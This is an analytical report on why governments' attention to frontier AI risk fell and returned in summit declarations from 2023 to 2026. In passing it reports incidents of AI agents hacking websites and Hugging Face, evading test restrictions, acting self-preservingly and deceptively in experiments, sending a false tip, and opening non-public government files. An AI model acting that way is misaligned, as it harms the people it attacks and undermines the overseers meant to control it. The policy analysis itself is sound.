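The choice of text matters most for Seoul. The table uses the declaration by leaders of ten countries, which does not mention biological or cyber dangers or loss of control. The next day, ministers from 27 countries issued a statement that described in detail the risk of models helping with biological and chemical weapons or evading human oversight. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the statement as an agreement to set "red lines" on AI risk.

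The Seoul column uses the leaders' declaration, so the table shows a gradual decline beginning in Seoul. If it used the ministers' statement instead, two of the three answers on frontier dangers would change from "No" to "Yes", Seoul would look much more like Bletchley, and the table would show an abrupt decline beginning in Paris.

The ministers' text from Seoul is arguably the better match for the other columns, because nearly as many countries signed it as signed at Bletchley. The leaders' declaration, however, comes from a higher level of government. The safest conclusion is that attention had not clearly fallen by May 2024. Whether the trend from 2023 to 2026 looks smooth depends on which Seoul text is used.

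### Who signed, and who was missing

A declaration by a few willing governments will usually be stronger than one that nearly every country has to accept. So the difference between the New Delhi declaration and the Paris Call might reflect which governments took part more than any change in their views.

At least seven of the nine states on the Dutch copy of the Paris Call had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration: Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway. Canada, France and Japan signed all five texts for which the table gives counts, and the rates for the word "risk" in those texts were 15.9, 5.9, 1.3, 0 and 14.8.

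This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that governments worried about frontier risk signed one text and unworried governments signed the other. It also shows that a signature reveals little about a government's concerns. Canada's endorsement of the New Delhi text shows only that its government found nothing intolerable in it, and does not mean that the government had stopped worrying about pathogens in February and started again by November.

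The United States and China have not formally joined the recovery. Both accepted the Bletchley text, which refers to "catastrophic" harm, and both endorsed New Delhi, but neither signed the Paris Call. The Paris Call's wording is at 93% of the Bletchley rate, but it has 18 countries to Bletchley's 29, and the United States and China build most frontier models. Their absence matters much more than the 93% for judging which laboratories the signatories can regulate.

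The number of countries backing the 2025 statement depends on the date of the count. The Élysée's first list has 58 national entries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61. Macron gave the figure of 18 for the Paris Call in his video message to the Bridgetown summit, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Bridgetown has no comparable number because, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, it was unclear who would formally support the hosts' appeal.

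### The host's influence

Hosts choose the themes and usually prepare the first draft, so each text partly reflects what the host government wanted. France offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison because it hosted both Paris meetings under the same president. The word "risk" appeared 1.3 times per 1,000 words in the first text and 14.8 times in the second, 21 months later.

The host's nationality therefore can't explain the change, but the type of meeting can explain some of it. The 2025 summit had five themes, including culture and public services. The November meeting had only one, so its text would naturally repeat that subject's vocabulary.

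The fairest test of recovery will be the Geneva summit in June 2027, because it belongs to the same series as the earlier summits and most countries will presumably attend. If its declaration covers cyberattacks and loss of control, frontier risk will have returned to the summit declarations. Until then, the evidence of recovery comes from separate meetings and appeals.

### A larger crowd and fewer warnings

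Attendance moved almost exactly opposite to the word counts. Bletchley had about 100 participants, Paris had more than 1,000, and New Delhi had a recorded total of 600,000, according to Alanoca and Okolo. The meeting that produced the Paris Call drew only about 50 people, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

The New Delhi figure is not comparable with the others because India opened its summit to the public. Its total includes visitors as well as delegates, while all 100 people at Bletchley had invitations. The jump from 1,000 to 600,000 reflects strong public interest in AI in India and the government's ambitions for the event, but it doesn't show whether officials discussed engineered pathogens.

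Attendance set a record in the same week that the word "risk" disappeared from the declaration, which shows why "attention" should not be treated as one quantity.

### Speeches at the General Assembly

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has counted the leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly, and his count covers nearly every government. There were three in 2017 and 135 in September 2026, as the last section reported. In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill put the 2025 figure at close to 50.

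The count rose from about 50 UN members to 135 within one year, or from roughly 26% to 70% of the membership. This comparison is much more informative than the rise from three in 2017, which mostly reflects the arrival of chatbots that few leaders had heard of at the time. Gill links the one-year rise to the incidents in which AI models hacked into websites.

He reported that 50 leaders mentioned AI in 2025 but gave no figures for 2023 or 2024, so we cannot tell from the series whether attention had fallen by 2025.

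It is also unclear what Gill counted. He told Goldberg that 135 countries "mentioned AI, including its risks", but according to the UN News report in Global Issues, 135 leaders raised concerns. A president who only praised AI for helping farmers might belong in the first count but not the second. The concerns were not necessarily about frontier AI either. In the same interview, Gill stressed that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories. He helped to organise the Bridgetown summit and had an interest in showing momentum, although anyone can check the speeches.

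Support for the Norwegian and Finnish appeal is a narrower measure of attention, but a better one for frontier risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters on 22 September. By 20 November, the number of countries had grown by about half, to 32. But the list shrinks only if a supporter withdraws, so it can't show when interest fades.

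### A survey that barely moved

For its annual *Global Risks Report*, the World Economic Forum asks experts to judge how severe more than 30 risks will be over the next two and the next ten years. The rank of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" changed very little while references to risk were disappearing from the summit texts.

| Edition | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
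| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

The Forum surveys experts in the months before publication, so those surveyed for the 2024 edition answered before the Bletchley summit, and those surveyed for the 2026 edition answered after Paris. Between the two surveys, governments stopped mentioning frontier dangers in summit statements, but the experts moved AI up one place in the long-term ranking. This is some evidence that attention fell in diplomacy and that specialists had not come to think AI was safer.

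The World Economic Forum's risk ranking is limited evidence of how much attention AI receives. A rank depends on the other risks in the list, so AI can move up just because experts worry less about something else. The AI category is also broad enough to include both biased hiring software and loss of control, though the Forum lists misinformation separately. The 2027 edition will be the first to reflect the incidents of summer 2026. A large rise in the two-year ranking would be more informative than one in the ten-year ranking, where AI is already near the top.

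### Words, institutions and binding rules

The Paris summit statement did not mention frontier dangers, and by New Delhi even the general vocabulary of risk had disappeared from summit texts. That language returned at about its old density in a November 2026 text, which made more specific promises than the Bletchley declaration. But fewer countries signed it, and the United States and China were not among them. Some governments' willingness to write about these risks has recovered strongly, but nearly universal agreement to sign such a text has not yet returned.

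Public institutions followed a different timetable from the summits. The British institute and the American center both kept testing for dangerous capabilities when these received the least attention at the summits, and the American center signed new testing agreements three months after the New Delhi summit. Its worst period came later, as international attention was recovering. It lost its director in July 2026 and had stopped publishing research by November, the month of the Paris Call.

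There were also gains, such as the UN's scientific panel and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. By the end of 2026, more places had institutions able to work on frontier risk, but one of the two most important testing bodies had become less useful to outsiders.

Binding rules followed the pattern of fall and recovery least closely. When governments met at Bletchley in November 2023, the main legal duty on frontier developers was an American reporting requirement that was only a few days old. Donald Trump ended it in January 2025, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply that August, and California passed its own law on catastrophic risk in September. By February 2026, when the New Delhi declaration left out the word "risk", frontier developers therefore had more legal obligations than at the time of Bletchley, though only in some jurisdictions. The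 Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules in August 2026, but legislators had set that date two years earlier, so it was not a response to the summer's incidents. None of the declarations that autumn placed a new legal duty on developers.

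## Why attention fell and which explanations fit the record

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Three weeks later, the Paris summit produced a statement that did not mention pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control. Much of the Paris agenda predated both events, so they probably don't fully explain the omission.

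*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests for AI, holds that the renaming of the institutes and the change of emphasis at the summits had independent causes, although they all led away from testing for catastrophic risk before release. That is plausible, so a search for one cause is unpromising. But the suggested causes would have started the decline at different times, so the record can at least rule out some of them as the main explanation.

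### The change of government in Washington

The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* connects Vance's speech in Paris to the new administration's wider programme, including an executive order against "federal censorship". It interprets Meta's decision to drop its third-party fact-checkers shortly before that order as a sign that companies were falling into line. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the administration's emphasis on opportunity among the obstacles for China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

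If the change of US administration was the main cause, attention should have held steady through 2024 and then dropped, most sharply in the United States. The second part of that prediction, a later drop that was sharpest in the United States, is right. The new administration ended the reporting requirement for large training runs within hours of the inauguration, and no other government reversed itself so abruptly.

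Attention to systemic risk began to fall before Donald Trump returned to office, so his return does not explain the start of the decline. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers focused heavily on risk and mentioned tests for models that copy themselves, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The G7's 2024 texts, one of which was about tourism, gave more space to AI's benefits alongside its risks. CEPA dates the change of emphasis at the AI summits from the Seoul summit, eight months before Trump's return. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the most advanced models in September 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

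Other governments may have followed the American lead in 2025, but this is hard to prove. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) reported that Britain and the EU were making changes of their own in the days around the Paris summit, "whether because of the Trump administration’s cues or not". The new administration did not start the decline in attention, but it very probably deepened it.

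### DeepSeek and the fear of falling behind

A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) attributes the summit's new name to "a fear of falling behind on AI". Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) reports that some observers attribute the technology companies' turn towards Trump to opportunism and American fear of losing ground to China.

DeepSeek made that fear more concrete. During the Paris summit, TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* repeated the company's claim that it had built its chatbot on a relatively low budget. If American developers think they are a year ahead of their Chinese competitors, a proposed safety test that delays each new model by two months would use up a sixth of their lead. If they then learn they are only four months ahead, the same test would use up half of it.

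Governments were also competing for investment, and those hoping to attract data centres had little reason to spend summits discussing risks such as pathogens. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Campos and Touzet, lists investment announcements from early 2025, including $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project and $137 billion from the Bank of China for AI infrastructure.

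Competition for investment fits the timing better than DeepSeek's release does. France could hardly have arranged €109 billion in commitments in the three weeks after R1 appeared, so the competition must have begun earlier, and it is also compatible with the gradual shift of 2024. DeepSeek's release came too late to explain that shift. It also coincided with the inauguration, so nobody can use the dates to separate its effect on American policy from the new president's.

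DeepSeek's success did not have to make safety less important either. A week after the release, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argued that the Paris summit was an opportunity for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety and security measures, but they did not take it. Several governments blocked DeepSeek's app from official devices because of security concerns, and in June the American testing center was told to look for hidden behaviour in foreign models. DeepSeek's clearest effect on policy was therefore probably to draw attention to the risk of espionage and sabotage through Chinese software.

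### The hosts and their longer guest lists

Campos and Touzet put more weight on France's own choices. They write that France modelled the summit on the UN's climate conferences, that banners there promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that the programme had no slot for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul.

France's preferences were clear well before the summit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, called for three initiatives:

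- a €500 million fund for public-interest AI;
- a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing in developing countries;
- a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

The ideas came from France's national AI commission, which reported in March 2024, eight months before the American election. The third idea would have been stricter than anything governments agreed at Bletchley. One of the five planned workstreams also covered "trust, safety and security". France wanted a broader summit from the start, but its early plans do not show that it wanted to leave out frontier risk.

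The host's freedom to set the agenda explains the choice of themes well, but it explains the direction of attention over the whole period less well. If hosts determined the agenda, attention should have risen and fallen as the summit moved between countries. Instead it fell under two hosts in a row, France and India, although they are not really independent cases because both wanted investment.

The number of participants grew at the same time. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared the 28 participants at Bletchley and Seoul with the more than 90 countries that France expected. They warned that such a large meeting would be more legitimate but harder to manage, and could have difficulty producing concrete results. If this growth explains the decline, attention to systemic risk should have dropped suddenly in 2025. The declarations roughly fit that pattern if the ministers'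 text represents Seoul.

Wider participation could have this effect because the newcomers cared about other things, or because a large group can agree only on mild wording. The evidence favours the second reason. Hindustan Times reported that Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and Kazakhstan were among the early supporters of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal for mandatory tests. CEPA thinks the New Delhi declaration was deliberately kept broad by avoiding firm expectations on testing, disclosure and liability.

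Neither version easily explains China's record. China signed the Bletchley declaration, stayed out of the Seoul declaration and signed again in Paris (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Bletchley had the strongest warnings of the three, so strong warnings alone can't explain why China didn't sign in Seoul.

### Two years without a disaster

The simplest explanation came from the Indian official Abhishek Singh, who said before the New Delhi summit that governments had moved on because the worst had not happened. Warnings sound more speculative each year they fail to come true. If this explanation is right, attention should have declined gradually after 2023 and recovered after a serious incident.

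This explanation fits the fall and the return, but not the initial rise, since no disaster preceded the Bletchley summit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces the rise to a 2023 open letter about careless competition between laboratories, and to a one-sentence statement two months later that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and officials badly wanted someone to explain it.

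In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that this gave safety experts an advantage they could use only once. They taught policymakers how the technology worked and warned them about it at the same meeting. By the time every ministry had its own AI advisers, policymakers no longer needed the lesson, and the warning had to compete with other advice.

New evidence of danger was not enough to restore governments' attention. The Japan Times complained in June 2025 that they were losing interest just as researchers found self-preserving and deceptive behaviour in AI models. Those findings came mostly from experiments. Politicians probably reacted so differently when agents broke into Hugging Face a year later because that attack had a victim outside the laboratory.

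### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known theory of how public problems rise and fade is older than any of these events. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, proposed an "issue-attention cycle" to explain why Americans rarely stay interested in a domestic problem for long, even when nobody has solved it. The cycle has five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
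2. The public suddenly discovers the problem and is confident that somebody can solve it quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others are bored.
5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the institutions created for it usually survive.

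Much of Downs's account fits frontier risk. In May 2024 ministers hoped to have common thresholds for severe risk ready within nine months, which looks like the confidence of his second stage. It then became clearer that any threshold strict enough to stop a model might also drive away investment. The institutes set up because of the early interest remained after it faded, and the return of attention in 2026 could be one of the revivals Downs expected.

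Downs also said that problems go through the cycle when most people do not suffer from them directly, their causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting or have stopped being so. The first two conditions describe frontier risk before 2026 well. The third is doubtful because AI itself remained exciting, with interest in its commercial uses growing while interest in its dangers declined.

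A more serious difference is that Downs wrote about existing problems, such as poverty, which had often been at their worst before the public noticed them. Frontier risk was mostly a forecast in 2023, and the models became more capable as attention fell. Downs was also writing about the American public, whereas diplomats from dozens of countries wrote the summit texts. His theory describes the sequence of events better than it explains their timing, because its stages have no fixed length and a decline in 2024, 2025 or 2030 would fit it.

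A rival model by Hilgartner et al. treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for space in arenas such as newspapers and parliaments, each of which has a limited "carrying capacity". This model fits the Paris summit better, because frontier risk could lose attention there even if nobody had grown bored of it. It was competing with energy, culture, jobs and €200 billion of European investment for two days of leaders' time.

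### What happens to institutions after the peak

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the US federal government. It counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Nearly every area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where it could compare activity before and after the peak, such as defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

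Much of the later activity was what they call succession, in which a new organisation replaces an old one and takes on similar problems. In commerce, successions made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. The American AI Safety Institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a good example. The end of Biden's reporting duty was closer to termination, though it abolished a rule and not an organisation.

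Their figures measure reorganisation, and they acknowledge that officials can change an organisation chart without changing the work. The 66% therefore doesn't measure how much more governments did about these problems. It does suggest that a new name is normal after a peak of public concern, and so is weak evidence that the work was abandoned.

This supports the claim that concern about frontier risk moved to regulators and technical bodies instead of declining. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* came close to that claim in May 2026, calling the concern a "mainstream political and institutional priority" three months after a summit declaration that didn't include the word "risk". But most of the institutions it mentions date from 2023 and 2024, so they show that governments cared in those years.

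Better evidence comes from after the Paris summit. In April 2025, scientists from different countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research, and in July the EU published its Code of Practice. The scientists' later paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), argues that competing countries and companies can safely share some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

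The transfer was only partial. Nobody took over the American reporting duty. Regulators and scientists could not set the common threshold that leaders had promised at Seoul, because that needs political agreement between countries. *Position* adds that research at the largest laboratories other than Anthropic has moved away from ambitious attempts to understand how models work internally, so at least one kind of technical work also shrank.

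### Pressure from companies

Companies had an obvious interest in a weaker agenda. Nadesalingam's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* compares the recent summits to a trade fair where technology firms lobby governments. He writes that about 150 academics attended the New Delhi summit, but many hundreds of people from industry had the more prominent platforms. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held a round table with chief executives but not one with universities.

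This kind of access gives companies a chance to influence a text, but it does not show that they asked anyone to remove frontier risk from it. Nadesalingam cites no such request.

The documented cases of company lobbying concern binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters opposing a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his stated reason was that a law limited to the largest models could miss dangers from smaller ones. In Brussels, companies pressed for a less demanding Code of Practice by threatening not to sign it.

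Lobbying therefore explains delays and weaker laws better than it explains the wording of non-binding declarations. The final Code further weakens the link between lobbying and the fall in attention. After months of industry pressure, it kept loss of control and biological weapons as compulsory subjects and made discrimination a conditional one, so any attempt by companies to get frontier risk off the European agenda failed.

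### Why vagueness is a poor explanation

Another possibility is that governments lost interest because nobody could say precisely what systemic risk was. Palumbo gives this some support, since he complains that there is no worked-out theory of how AI outputs bring down a social system. But he is criticizing the law, not recounting the history of the summits.

The vagueness of "systemic risk" makes the rules harder to apply, but it seems to have had little effect on whether leaders talked about the danger. Governments gave the concept most attention in November 2023, when it was at least as vague as during the decline that followed. Attention fell in 2024 and 2025, just as the concept was most precise, with the ministers' statement at Seoul and then the Code's four specified risks. In November 2026, when attention was high again, the Paris Call referred to "cascading systemic risks" without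 defining them.

### The return as a test

A cause that did not change between the New Delhi summit and the Paris Call cannot by itself explain why their texts differ so much.

| Suggested cause | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US administration | Trump | Trump |
| Rivalry with China | Strong | Strong, with a new channel for incidents |
| Host and agenda | India, seven themes | France, frontier AI only |
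| Countries that signed | 90 | 18 by 23 November |
| Visible incidents | None on this scale | Several break-ins by AI agents |
| Large AI developers | Promises on usage data and languages | Heads of three companies had backed slower development |
| Meaning of "systemic risk" | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| EU rules for frontier models | In force | In force and enforceable |

The first two rows are evidence against any explanation based only on the US administration and its rivalry with China. US-China relations had not obviously improved before the incidents either. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue on 23 July, suggests the opposite.

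But the factors in five other rows changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the Paris Call which of them mattered. Perhaps any text by 18 willing governments on a single subject would have mentioned loss of control, even if no AI agents had attacked anyone.

The speeches at the UN General Assembly are a better test of this. The number of leaders who raised AI rose from about 50 in September 2025 to 135 in September 2026. A new host or a shorter guest list can't explain the rise, because the forum, its membership and the American president were the same in both years, and no host set the theme. The count covers more than frontier risk, but together with the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, which cited recent break-ins by AI systems, it makes the incidents the most likely cause of the renewed attention.

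The factors that did not change may still explain the limits of the 2026 return. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. The US government was active on frontier risk but preferred arrangements it controlled. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. In November the Treasury secretary joined Macron's meeting but did not sign the text. The administration thus seems to have become interested in the danger while remaining hostile to international rules. Less is known about China's reasons. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that China's leaders had expressed concern about AI safety but gave priority to economic growth.

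Some signatories of the Call wanted flexibility for themselves. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Washington and Beijing are therefore not responsible for every weakness in the Call, since they did not sign it and had no need to weaken it.

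### Signs of change before July

Attention had begun to return, to a limited extent, before the attack on Hugging Face. By April 2026 the Financial Stability Board was collecting information about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. In May the American center signed new testing agreements with three developers, and in June Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. All of this happened under the administration that had told the Paris summit not to worry so much about safety. Its policy was therefore less constant than the first row of the table suggests.

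The spring activity was mostly about cyberattacks and involved financial officials, testers and the White House. It produced no joint declaration by heads of government and no call to keep AI under human control. The summer's incidents probably widened a concern that specialists already had and brought it to their leaders.

The hacks were themselves partly a product of advances in the models' capabilities. Agents that can find and exploit software flaws worry bank supervisors even when no agent has escaped from a test. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives both the hacks and AI's rapid progress in mathematics as the background to the Paris Call. The heads of AI companies made their public appeals after these developments and before the Call. If the models had improved just as quickly without breaking into anything, attention might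 still have recovered, but more slowly.

### What one reversal can establish

Suppose we scored attention at 100 for Bletchley, 30 for New Delhi and 90 for the autumn of 2026. At least two explanations would fit those scores equally well. The American change could have lowered attention by 40 points and fading novelty by 30, or the American change by 10 and fading novelty by 60. In both cases, the incidents then raised it by 60.

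The reversal therefore shows that an unfriendly administration and a race with China are not enough to keep frontier risk off the agenda. It doesn't show how much either contributed to the fall in attention. It also doesn't show that the lack of an incident caused the fall, because an incident can restore attention that was lost for other reasons.

A combination of causes fits most of the record so far. Novelty faded and competition for investment grew from 2024. The French and Indian hosts and their larger guest lists then made it easy to leave frontier risk out of the summit texts, and the new US administration deepened the decline. The dates support the first part of this account better than they support any ranking of the rest. A second quiet period under the same US administration, or a serious incident under a different one, would provide useful evidence.

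### Whether the early focus was excessive

None of these explanations shows that attention should have fallen. A government's reasons for dropping a subject, whether bad or understandable, do not establish how much attention the subject deserved.

The French organisers thought systemic risk deserved less attention. According to Campos and Touzet, they played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. The case for their view is stronger than that phrase suggests. In 2023 no model could do what the most alarming warnings described, and as late as January 2025 the International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Officials have limited time, and AI was already affecting job applicants, artists and electricity grids. Rules written for hypothetical systems may also fit real ones badly. Companies that warn most loudly about their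 own products can benefit too, because the warnings make the products sound powerful and the resulting rules may be too expensive for smaller competitors.

*Profitable Panic*, a blog post from the autumn of 2026, extends this argument to the return of attention that year. It compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, where nobody reports the flights that land safely. In one of the alarming incidents, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, but a spam filter caught it. When OpenAI paused training, its commercial products kept running. The Indian Express article *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* likewise asks whether agents that evade the rules of a test are good evidence that people will lose control of more capable systems.

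Part of this is right. The agenda at Bletchley was too narrow, and the incidents of 2026 did not confirm all the warnings of 2023. Those incidents involved hacking and agents that got around restrictions. Nobody used a model to cause a pandemic, and people were able to stop the agents once they knew about them.

But the quiet years justified only a small change of mind. Suppose that in 2023 an official thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was either 5% or 0.5%, and considered the two equally likely. The chance of two quiet years is about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. After those two years, the official should still give the higher figure a probability of

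0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.9900) ≈ 48%.

Meanwhile the models were improving, which was a reason to raise the estimate again. Frontier risk also needed attention before it became urgent, because recruiting testers, agreeing on methods and passing laws takes years. The argument about limited time supports adding jobs and discrimination to the agenda, as Paris did, but not removing a paragraph on cyberattacks.

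The comparison with plane crashes also weakens the sceptics' case, since aviation is safe partly because airlines have to report what goes wrong. *Profitable Panic* itself mentions that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics website. Prompt reporting would have been useful whether the risk of catastrophe was 5% or zero. In July 2025 the EU's Code of Practice set deadlines of days for reporting serious incidents, but the declarations from Paris and New Delhi included no request for other countries to do the same.
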